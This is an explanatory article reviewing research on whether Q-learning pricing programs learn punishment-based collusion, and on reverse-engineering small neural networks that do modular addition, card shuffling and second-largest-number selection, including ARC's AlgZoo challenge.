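In this small market, a policy called win-stay-lose-shift does punish price cuts. A program following it charges the high price if both firms charged the same price in the last round, and the low price otherwise. Suppose both programs follow it and one cuts its price once. That program earns 0.368 in that round. Both then charge the low price for one round, earning 0.223 each, before returning to the high price. With profit in the second round multiplied by the discount factor of 0.95, the program that cut its price earns 0.368 + 0.95 × 0.223 = 0.580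 over the two rounds, compared with 0.658 if it had left its price alone. When both programs follow this policy, neither can do better by switching to any other.

Of 1,000 simulated runs, 41% ended with both programs using win-stay-lose-shift. About 53% ended in pairs of policies that were not equilibria, meaning at least one program could have done better with a different policy. Prices could be high in those pairs too. Den Boer and colleagues also showed that non-collusive policies can produce the same drop and recovery after a forced price cut. The price pattern is therefore consistent with punishment, but it doesn't establish that punishment is keeping prices high. With 15 prices, the number of possible pairs of policies has 530 digits, so they can't all be listed as they were for two prices.

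The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in 2026 adds practical objections. Q-learning takes so long to reach collusive policies that the profits hardly matter to the firm by then. The result also requires competitors to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings and list of prices, and that much coordination itself suggests a cartel.

The original team accepted part of the criticism. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) agreed that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible by design. They called such cases spurious, and called collusion genuine when a scheme of reward and punishment supports the high prices. They attributed the difference to how, and how much, the programs explore. An earlier version of the reply, *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* by Calzolari, Calvano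 and colleagues, distinguished random exploration from mechanical exploration, in which high starting values push the program to try each price in turn. The team maintained that programs that explore at random, as theirs had in 2020, learn genuine collusion.

### An audit of 1,024 trained pairs

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested that claim on the 2020 market. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs for two million rounds each, then switched learning off and examined the finished tables. The average price-based index was 0.668. The forced cut worked as before. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and in 98% of pairs both prices returned to their earlier levels.

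They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and prices recovered just as they had after a forced cut. Epivent and Lambin had already seen this response in the same market. Punishing a price rise would be odd in a cartel, but the result doesn't rule out punishment, because a strict enough rule could penalise any departure from the usual prices.

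The recovery turned out to be weak evidence too. With learning off, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so one can trace where all 225 possible pairs end up. For 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle of prices. Such programs will return to their usual prices after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found the same thing in 92% of their sessions, and had taken it as a sign that the programs reliably restart cooperation. For comparison, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the test on tables of random numbers. These also returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though they took 14 rounds on average, compared with five for the trained programs.

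Punishment may not be needed to explain the low prices on the way back either. A table can jump from any pair of prices to any other, so prices need not climb back smoothly. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that the best price against a rival choosing at random is 1.58, which is close to the prices the programs charge after a disturbance. The response could be partly left over from early training, when both programs chose at random, but this is only a guess.

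The next test paired programs from different training runs. If each program had learned a strategy for colluding, it should still collude to some extent with another program that had learned in the same way. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran this test, the average index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It was no higher for programs whose original pairs had settled on the same price. Calvano and colleagues had run a similar test in 2020 but let the programs keep learning. Their profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then largely recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. Re-pairing therefore lowers prices at first, but they can rise again if the programs keep learning.

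The most direct test of punishment was whether undercutting was profitable. A forced one-round price cut lost money in 92% of the pairs, as the 2020 paper would predict. But a firm that wanted to exploit its rival would plan several moves ahead instead of cutting once and returning to its old table. Once the rival's table is fixed, its reaction to every situation is known, so a computer can find the most profitable plan exactly without listing all the possible policies, which had been the obstacle with 15 prices. The best plan was on average 17.5% more profitable than the program's own policy. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were doing as well as possible against their partner, and only one pair consisted of two such programs.

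This seems to contradict the 2020 paper, which reported that in about half of its sessions both programs played best responses at their usual prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the earlier check as changing one move at a time and assuming that the program would then go back to its own table. A program that can't gain from any single change at its usual prices can still gain from a longer plan that leaves them.

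They also tested whether a table of this size could hold a punishment rule by writing two such rules by hand. One punished a price cut for as long as it lasted, and the other punished it forever. Both worked, and each showed up as clean bands on a chart of the table. The trained tables looked like random speckle everywhere except around the usual prices. When the trained programs faced a scripted opponent that would cooperate until it was undercut and never cooperate again after that, 77% of them undercut it within four rounds.

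Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the programs stop trying alternatives, not because alternatives would fail. As exploration fades, the programs visit only a few situations near their usual prices, and the values in the rest of the table are based on old or limited experience. The evidence that punishment isn't what keeps prices high is strong for this market, since an average gain of 17.5% remains available despite the threat. This doesn't show that the response has no effect, because a rival that cut its price once and then went back would still lose money.

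The audit covers only one kind of program in one market with one set of demand conditions. Its main training procedure also differed from the original in using a fixed number of rounds, with a restart every 10,000. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the results held, but the average gain from the best plan shrank to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to show how much of the gap longer or different training would close. Their explanation of why training produces such tables is less certain than their measurements. It correctly predicted that prices would fall if the programs had to choose from a finer list of prices with the same amount of training, and the index dropped from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200. But other explanations based on poor exploration would predict much the same.

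### German petrol stations

Outside the simulations, the best-known evidence comes from a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors. According to Chica and colleagues, stations that adopted algorithmic pricing software raised their margins, but only in markets with more than one station. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because if it had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without a local competitor should have gained too.

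The petrol station data can't show how the higher margins arose. The researchers saw prices and margins, not the learning inside the programs, so they couldn't force a price cut, swap partners or compute the best plan against a rival's table. Learned punishment, correlated errors and a failure to discover undercutting could each produce higher margins where stations compete. So could a software supplier that designs its product to keep prices up for all its customers. The stations' software may not resemble Q-learning. In the 2020 simulations, a typical pair of programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take about eight years at one price change every five minutes.

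## Small networks trained to do clock arithmetic

Researchers have had more success explaining small neural networks that do clock arithmetic than explaining the pricing tables. These networks have become a standard test of reverse-engineering, which means figuring out how a trained system works from its parameters and internal activity. The networks do modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock face has modulus 12, so four hours after 11 o'clock is 3 o'clock. With modulus 7, 5 + 4 = 2.

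The best-studied of these networks has more than 200,000 parameters, so it is simple only because it has one narrow task. That task has only 12,769 possible questions, each with an exact answer, so researchers can check the network's answer to every one.

### Late success

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add with modulus 113. Transformers are the type of network behind most chatbots, and they use a component called attention to combine information from different parts of the input. The researchers trained the networks on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. The networks soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, as if they had memorised a list of answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, accuracy on the test pairs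 rose to nearly 100%.

Power and co-authors first reported this behaviour in 2022 and called it grokking. It was surprising because accuracy on the training pairs was already perfect, so it did not show that anything was still changing. Someone who had stopped training a few thousand passes earlier would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

### Numbers on a circle

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places each number on a circle and adds angles. With modulus 7, neighbouring numbers are a seventh of a turn apart, or 51.4 degrees. That puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The network doesn't need to calculate the remainder separately, because a full turn leads back to the same place.

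The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself, so it has to add angles with a trigonometric identity:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

For 5 and 4 this gives (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) = −0.22, the cosine of 102.9 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine, 0.97. The network then scores every candidate answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and A + B. For 2 the difference is zero, so it scores 1, the highest possible value. For 3 the difference is 51.4 degrees, so it scores 0.62.

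With modulus 113, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore uses several circles at once. On the second circle each number is two steps further round than the last, on the third it is three steps, and so on. The number of steps is the circle's frequency. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, but a wrong answer that does well on one does badly on another:

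| Frequency | Score of 2 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −0.90 |
| Total | 3.00 | −0.50 |

The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies out of a possible 56.

They checked this account by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network to see what changes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, the error score that training reduces. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise. When they replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas made of sines and cosines at a single frequency, the loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change.

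Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for, they could trace when each part of the mechanism had appeared during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples. The circles took shape between then and about pass 9,400, although accuracy on new pairs hardly moved. Over the next few thousand passes, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new pairs jumped. They attributed the change to weight decay, a part of the training procedure that constantly shrinks the parameters, because the circles solve the task with smaller parameters than a memorised list needs. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or something like it. The sudden improvement therefore came at the end of a gradual process, though they could not predict when it would happen.

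### The clock and the pizza

The identity for adding angles requires multiplication. Attention can multiply one input by another, but ReLU units, which cut off negative totals, cannot. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a network with its attention fixed at a constant value. It still learned addition modulo 59, and they worked out how it did so.

In the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues found, the network takes the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. With modulus 7, 5 + 4 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. The midpoint for 5 and 4 is at 231.4 degrees, and the midpoint for 1 and 1 is directly across the centre, at 51.4 degrees. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line nearest the midpoint. The areas nearest to each line look like slices, so Zhong and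 colleagues called this algorithm the Pizza and the angle-adding one the Clock. The Pizza needs absolute values instead of products, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, one for positive numbers and one for negative.

The Pizza separates the right answer from its neighbours less clearly when the two numbers being added are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. For 5 + 4, the right answer, 2, scores 0.34 more than its neighbour 3. For 3 + 6, which also makes 2, it scores only 0.08 more. With the Clock, the difference is 0.38 for both sums. The network with fixed attention showed the Pizza's pattern, and the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Other networks used several imperfect Pizzas side by side, or arrangements with no circle.

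Zhong and colleagues thought that Nanda's account was right for networks with ordinary attention, but that it could no longer be assumed to hold for similar networks that learned the same task. Several mechanisms can solve the same task, and small changes to a network's width or attention were enough to change which one it learned.

### One algorithm after all?

Two years later, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. They took one network of each kind from those Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined whole groups of hidden units that share a frequency. Each unit receives the sum of two waves, one for each input number. If the two waves are in step in every unit, the group carries only the sum of two points on a circle, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint.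 The waves were in step in both networks. Among hundreds of networks trained with modulus 59, those with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur in practice.

If they are right, Nanda and colleagues correctly identified the circles and the cosine peaks, but not the step that combines the two numbers. Their ablations might not have revealed this, because most of them removed or kept whole frequencies, which both algorithms use. However, the newer claim rests on a single modulus, and a shared first step does not explain why the two networks that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely behaved differently. The right answer's score depended more on the distance between the two inputs in the Pizza network than in the Clock network (0.17 versus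 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less dependence).

Much the same team had already proposed a more abstract kind of unity. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compared the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the possibilities, and together they leave one number. In the networks, each hidden unit is active when the answer lies within a certain stretch of its circle. The stretches on different circles contain different numbers, and only the right answer is in all of them.

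McCracken and colleagues had started with a stricter hypothesis, that a network would follow the theorem exactly whenever the modulus could be split into factors. But the networks often learned only one frequency that fitted the factors, along with several that did not, and the units for both kinds behaved alike. The looser version covers Clocks, Pizzas and plainer networks without attention. It also led to the successful prediction that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. But it does not describe how a particular network does the sums, so it cannot settle the argument about the Clock. It also does not explain why the plainest networks learn every possible frequency while those that first learn a position for each number learn only a handful, which McCracken and colleagues call an open question.

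Researchers may be able to compare two networks without fully explaining either. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task, which still requires knowing which parts matter. They check whether one network's internal activity is more like that of its own variants than that of the other network. If it isn't, they count the two mechanisms as equivalent. They calibrated the test on networks they built by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks that first sorted the list scored 0.43 on average against networks that sorted it another way, and 0.01 against networks that looked for duplicates.

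### Shuffling five cards

Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form another group, and any two done in sequence have the same effect as a single shuffle. Networks can learn to identify that single shuffle, but two teams that studied the same kind of network on this task reached different conclusions about how the networks do it.

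In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the idea of adding angles. A shuffle can be written as a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix for doing one after the other. They proposed that the network multiplies the two matrices and scores each candidate answer by how well its matrix matches the product.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that the hidden units check facts about individual cards instead. One unit might test whether the two shuffles together move the card in position 1 to position 5. This happens if, for example, the first shuffle moves the card to position 3 and the second moves whatever is in position 3 to position 5. The unit receives one of the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 from each shuffle, and the two numbers add up to zero only when the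 positions match. There are 25 such facts, one for each pair of starting and ending positions, and together they identify the combined shuffle. Stander and colleagues wrote that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about one's conclusions.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described real properties of single units but had not explained how the units work together. In their account, the network holds a set of points, and every shuffle rearranges those points among themselves. For four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. For five cards, they are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each unit compares one pair of points, so a set of five needs 25 units.

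This also explained a result that had puzzled readers of the earlier work. There are two ways to write the shuffles of five cards as four-by-four matrices, and networks learn one much more often than the other. The smallest set of points has five members for the common way and ten for the rare one, which therefore needs 100 units.

### From explanation to guarantee

Wu and colleagues also wanted a stricter test than ablation, so they repeated Stander's interventions on a network they knew could not be using Stander's mechanism. The results were in the same direction as Stander's, so the interventions gave only weak evidence for his explanation.

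They turned to compact proofs, a method that Gross and co-authors had introduced in 2024 with networks that pick the largest of four numbers. The method aims to use an explanation of how a network works to prove that it gets at least a certain share of answers right, with less computation than trying every input. If the explanation is accurate, it should make such a proof possible.

For the shuffling networks, the proof has four steps:

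1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate its margin, the amount by which it scores the right answer above the best wrong one. The idealised network treats all pairs of shuffles alike, so one calculation covers all 14,400.
3. For each pair, calculate an upper limit on how much of that margin the real network could lose, by scoring the right answer lower than the idealised network does, a wrong answer higher, or both.
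4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than that limit.

Suppose the margin is 5. If the real network can lose at most 3 of it on some pair, it must get that pair right. If it could lose 6, the proof cannot count that pair, even if the network in fact answers it correctly. A wrong explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee. It produces an idealised network that doesn't resemble the real one, and the guaranteed accuracy falls towards zero. An incomplete explanation has a similar effect, because the proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves open. (Researchers can instead ask an explanation for a best estimate of accuracy, as in the work on a 432-parameter network.)

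Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card task. Testing every input took 2.2 seconds per network and showed an average accuracy of 100%. Proofs based on Stander's explanation could guarantee only 0% accuracy for every network. Stander and colleagues had described when a unit's two inputs cancel, but many choices of numbers cancel in the right places, and some of those would give wrong answers elsewhere. Proofs based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half.

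Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor guarantees did not fit their explanation. Some had no units for certain pairs of points, and in others the units did not all compare the points along the same direction. They now claim to understand only about half of the networks, although all 100 looked alike from outside and had the properties that the earlier teams had described. A guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation, because turning an informal account into a proof involves choices. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions about Stander's account may have been harsher than necessary.

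### What happens during the delay

In the latest work on the shuffling task, *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) studied what the network does during grokking while it seems to make no progress. They trained 20 networks, which typically memorised their examples by step 390 and generalised at step 64,050. Each network can represent the shuffles in 120 dimensions. Before any training, Jeong and colleagues calculated from the symmetry of the task alone that the network should end up using a particular 16 of those dimensions.

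To test this, Jeong and colleagues confined some networks to the 16 dimensions from the start. These networks generalised after about 150 steps, before they had finished fitting the training examples. Networks confined to 16 random dimensions typically got no more than 14% of even the training examples right. Jeong and colleagues also calculated that blocking every set of dimensions that can distinguish all the shuffles would prevent any network from getting more than about 1 answer in 60 right. Ten networks blocked in this way each got exactly 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right, which is about that proportion.

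They also interrupted ordinary training runs at step 5,000 and turned the network's internal representation part of the way towards the predicted dimensions. This shortened the delay by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.1 for an equally large turn in a random direction.

For most of the delay, the part of the undisturbed networks' output that could apply to new examples tracked only whether a shuffle is odd or even. (A shuffle is even if an even number of swaps can produce it.) Knowing this only narrows 120 candidates to 60. The useful dimensions grew slowly during this time and became dominant at the end.

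This is unusually strong evidence about why training produces one mechanism and not another, because Jeong and colleagues made their predictions before they intervened. Two sets of 16 dimensions would have worked equally well, but all 20 networks ended up favouring the same one, and they do not know why. Their calculation also works only for tasks with a known mathematical symmetry, which most tasks lack.

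### A network that may have no rule to find

All these researchers picked tasks with a neat mathematical solution. Stephen Casper, a critic of the field, suspected that such choices had given people a false idea of what networks usually learn. In 2023 he set two challenges, each with a network trained on data labelled by a secret rule. Solvers had to find the rule and the network's mechanism. Two researchers solved the first, which used an image classifier, and then tried the second.

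The second network was a one-layer transformer that took two numbers from 0 to 112, like the one Nanda and colleagues had studied, but answered only 0 or 1. The correct answers, drawn as a 113-by-113 grid of black and white squares, form stripes and regions with straight and curved edges. The network got 98.6% of the squares right.

The two solvers argued that the network had not learned the rule at all. When they fixed its attention at average values, it still got 92.7% right. They found that two simple filters over the grid accounted for most of its answers, with the network answering 1 when both filters were on. In their view, it had memorised the shapes in compressed form and filled the gaps from neighbouring squares. If so, nobody could recover the rule from the parameters, because they do not contain it. To test their account, the solvers randomly swapped all the internal activity it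 treated as irrelevant, and 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

Casper declared the challenge solved, with a caveat. He agreed with the solvers that failing to recover the rule was not a loss for the field in general, but he called it a limitation and thought it should lower hopes of learning new facts about the world by reading them out of networks. He also wanted to know why the network's mistakes clustered near the curved edges when it had learned the irregular stripes so well.

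Another researcher later argued that the network does contain a coherent algorithm. Each row of the grid follows one of six patterns, such as all black or black then white, and the hidden units seem to colour the left part, the right part or the whole of a row. Four hand-picked units out of 1,024 were enough to reproduce 98.7% of the network's answers. Attention also appeared to matter more than the first solvers had thought. The network gave its original answer 92.9% of the time when all eight of its attention components were fixed, and 98.9% of the time when two of them were left free.

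To support this account, the researcher set the parameters of a similar network by hand, and the network got every label right. This shows that such a mechanism can work, but not that training had found it, and the researcher was not certain that it had. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a network could learn the row patterns and still place the edges by interpolating between examples. If the second account is right, the first missed much of the mechanism even though it passed its swapping test.

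## A 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest number

Researchers have also failed to fully explain a network with only 432 parameters, far fewer than the networks that do clock arithmetic. It takes a list of ten numbers and picks the position of the second-largest, which it gets right 95.3% of the time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for automatic ways to explain neural networks, presents it in *AlgZoo* (January 2026) alongside other small trained networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC's researchers fully understand a version with 10 parameters and more or less understand one with 32. They have not yet explained the 432-parameter version, although anyone with its parameters can reproduce all its answers.

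### One number at a time

The network is recurrent, which means that it repeats the same calculation for each number on the list and carries the results forward. It has 16 hidden units, and their 16 outputs make up its state. The state starts as all zeros. For each number on the list, the network calculates

new state = ReLU(R × old state + I × number)

and after the last number it calculates

scores = O × final state

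Its answer is the position with the highest score. I is a column of 16 weights, one for each unit. R is a 16-by-16 grid, which sets how strongly each unit affects every unit at the next step. O is a 10-by-16 grid that turns the final state into a score for each position. The smaller versions have the same three matrices:

| | 2 units, 2 numbers | 4 units, 3 numbers | 16 units, 10 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
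| Input weights (I) | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Recurrent weights (R) | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| Output weights (O) | 4 | 12 | 160 |
| Total | 10 | 32 | 432 |

ARC measures accuracy on random lists, drawing each number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

### Ten parameters, explained completely

In a list of two numbers, x and y, the second-largest is the smaller. ARC first rescaled the network's two units, A and B, which changes the parameters but not the answers. A then has an input weight of 1 and B has −1, so after the network processes x, A holds x if x is positive, B holds −x if x is negative, and the other unit holds zero.

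At the second step, each unit's total depends on the old values of both:

A's total = −p × A + q × B + y

B's total = r × A − s × B − y

In the trained network, p and s lie between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. The explanation needs no other details about the recurrent weights, except in one place.

Suppose x is positive. A then holds x and B holds zero, so the totals are y − px and rx − y. A is on when y is above px, and B is on when y is below rx. Because p is at most 1 and r is at least 1, there are only three cases. Let D be the score for the second position minus the score for the first, with u and v standing for two positive numbers that come from the output weights:

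| Second number | Units that are on | D |
|---|---|---|
| y below px | B | v(rx − y) |
| y between px and rx | A and B | (up + vr)x − (u + v)y |
| y above rx | A | u(px − y) |

D should be positive when y is the smaller number and negative when x is. It is correctly positive in the top row, because y is below both x and rx, and correctly negative in the bottom row, because y is above both x and px. When x is negative, there are three more cases of the same kind, with q and s in place of r and p. On a chart of x against y, the six cases are wedges that meet at the origin, and the network computes a linear formula in each one.

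The network can make mistakes only in the two middle wedges, where x and y are close together. In the middle row of the table, the two coefficients, up + vr and u + v, must be equal for the answer to always be right. Training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, and did the same in the other middle wedge.

The error rate follows from that number. The network should switch its answer along the line y = x, which has a slope of 1, but in the middle wedges it switches along lines whose slope is off by about 1/2,048. Near a slope of 1, the angle between two lines is half the difference in their slopes. The two wedges together therefore contain an angle of 1/2,048 radians in which the network is wrong. A full circle is 2π radians, and random pairs from this bell curve are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The error rate is

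(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

which is very close to the rate that ARC measured by running the network. ARC could also use the explanation to improve the network. If every weight is 1 or −1, with the signs that training chose, the coefficients match exactly and the network never makes a mistake.

### Counting coincidences

ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by a method it calls surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. A yes-or-no check that could equally well have gone either way adds one bit, like a coin toss. An explanation collects surprise whenever it relies on a fact about the parameters that might have been otherwise. Anything that remains surprising about the network's accuracy after the explanation also counts. For the 10-parameter network, the tally is:

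| What the explanation relies on | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each recurrent weight is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer wedges | 4 |
| Coefficients equal to 1 part in 2¹¹ in the two middle wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

(The comparisons in the outer wedges actually follow from the sizes of the recurrent weights, so a stricter count would give 36.)

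ARC claims full understanding when the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing the parameters. For example, a search that keeps the best of 1,024 candidates can account for 10 bits of luck. If an explanation relies on more luck than the training supplied, it has probably missed a reason why some of those facts go together. ARC considers 40 bits plausible for this network, since making the coefficients in the middle wedges so nearly equal probably took optimisation. This figure is a judgement rather than a measurement of what training did.

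The 32-parameter network has four units, handles lists of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC did not think that going through its linear regions one by one would be an adequate explanation. Its researchers instead dealt with several cases at once by using approximate symmetries, where parts of the network behave almost alike. This gave them two estimates of the accuracy, one needing less computation than the other, and a hand-built network that is right 99.99% of the time. They think they more or less fully understand the trained network, but they are less sure of this than they are for the smaller one.

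### Too many cases to check

The 432-parameter network has too many cases to check one by one. Each of its 16 units can be on or off at each of the 10 steps, which gives up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Many of these can never occur. At the first step, the pattern depends only on whether the first number is positive or negative, so only two of the 65,536 conceivable patterns are possible. The 10-parameter network likewise uses only six of its 16 conceivable patterns. But the number of regions still tends to grow exponentially with the number of steps.

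Checking every pattern would not produce a full explanation by ARC's standard, even if a computer were fast enough to do it. If each parameter takes up 32 bits, the network takes up 13,824 bits, and training can't have supplied more bits of optimisation than that. An explanation that checks each region separately could rely on vastly more.

ARC therefore looked for units with recognisable jobs. Units 2 and 4 turned out to form a pair that receives almost nothing from the other 14. At each step, they approximately follow

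new unit 2 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)

new unit 4 = ReLU(number − unit 2 − unit 4)

Together these two units keep track of the largest number so far, as in this example:

| Number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Unit 2 holds the maximum from before the latest number, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number beats it. (If every number so far is negative, both hold zero.)

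Three more units build on this pair. Unit 7 holds the gap between the latest number and the maximum so far. Unit 6 does the same but leaves the second most recent number out of the maximum, and unit 1 leaves out the third most recent. Leaving a number out helps because the maximum drops to the second-largest number if the largest was left out, and otherwise stays the same. ARC extended the pattern by hand to build a network that calculates the maximum with each of the ten positions left out in turn. That network is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 units and the trained network has only 16.

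ARC gives three reasons why this falls short of explaining the trained network. The five units it deciphered were the easy ones, with few strong connections, whereas most of the other 11 have strong connections to many units. ARC also has not matched most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network, so the trained network may solve the task in some other way. Finally, the descriptions of the five units are approximations. Their errors matter more for units further along the chain, and ARC has not worked out the total error.

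### Competing with sampling

Because of these gaps, ARC can't use what it knows to calculate how accurate the network should be. ARC calls such a calculation a mechanistic estimate, meaning one deduced from the network's parameters rather than inferred from examples. The estimate has to be close, but it doesn't have to come with a guarantee, as a compact proof does. A very crude estimate would be 10%, because the network chooses among ten positions, but that is 85 percentage points too low.

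ARC's more practical standard for an explanation is that its estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is a tough competitor. If somebody runs the network on 10,000 random lists and counts the right answers, the standard error is

√(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000) ≈ 0.002

or 0.2 percentage points. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so the whole experiment takes about 29 million, a trivial amount for a computer. To match it, a mechanistic estimate has to come within about 0.2 points using no more arithmetic than that. For the 10-parameter network ARC did far better, since a handful of calculations gave an estimate that would have taken tens of thousands of samples. ARC says that matching sampling on the 432-parameter network would be a major research breakthrough, and has set this as a public challenge.

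A single estimate could be close by luck, or because its author already knew the answer. ARC therefore wants to see a method's average error over many versions of the network, which anyone can make by adding noise to its parameters. It also released five more networks of the same shape, each trained from a different random start.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the idea with an example. If a network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, someone who is sampling would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. Someone using a mechanistic method may treat the outputs on those 100 inputs as known, but can draw conclusions about the other inputs only if the network's structure justifies them.

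ARC's matching sampling principle conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of parameters, that lets a mechanistic method do at least as well as sampling. If a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs when a simple calculation predicts 50%, and the gap is too big to be chance, something in the circuit must be causing it, and an explanation could point to the cause. ARC does not expect people to be able to read these explanations, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the networks, but it wants a program that can use them.

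### What readers found

Two readers of the AlgZoo post studied the 432-parameter network. One found that units 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The reader said this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

Martin Keane set every number on the list to zero except the two largest, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. Removing almost any unit reduced the accuracy sharply, so the network seems to need nearly all of them, including the 11 that ARC had not deciphered. The network appeared to store the answer in one of two ways, depending on whether the second-largest number came before or after the largest. In Keane's account, the state moves along a spiral as the network processes the list, and the output weights convert the state's angle into a position.

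ARC asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights rather than just observing them. Keane then looked at which units switch on and off after a large number, and found the sequence quite stable. Once the sequence is known, the remaining steps combine into a single linear calculation for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. There are only 90 such pairs, far fewer than the 2¹⁶⁰ patterns. But the formula uses only the two largest numbers, and the network makes no mistakes when the other eight are zero, so the formula can't predict the 4.7% error rate on ordinary lists. Keane was not sure that the work met ARC's brief.

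### How much understanding is enough

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether a standard like ARC's is worth meeting. Some have the ambitious aim of understanding networks completely. Others take the pragmatic view that partial understanding is enough if it helps with a particular job, such as finding out why a model fails on certain inputs. From the pragmatic side, ARC's demands look too strict. Nobody needs a theory of the 432-parameter network to learn its accuracy, because sampling gives the answer almost instantly. Keane's experiment already shows where the mistakes come from, which is probably what an engineer would want to know. (It doesn't offer an easy fix, since anyone who could pick out the two largest numbers would not need the network.)

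ARC replies that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. To understand a model with billions of parameters, they will probably first have to find it easy to understand one with a few hundred. ARC also says it is less interested in understanding for its own sake than in practical uses such as estimating the probability of rare failures, where sampling works badly and even partial success would help. For the same reason, it now concentrates on matching sampling, which it generally considers easier than passing the surprise-accounting test.

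The work on clock arithmetic and card shuffling supports ARC's case for a strict test, because several explanations there passed ablation tests but turned out to be incomplete or possibly wrong. A numerical estimate makes such gaps harder to overlook. But a true explanation can fail ARC's test because it is incomplete, and this is probably the case for the account of units 2 and 4. An explanation that passes may not satisfy the pragmatists, because a program could produce an excellent estimate from an explanation that no person can follow. ARC itself says its approach is ambitious and mechanistic but may not be interpretability.

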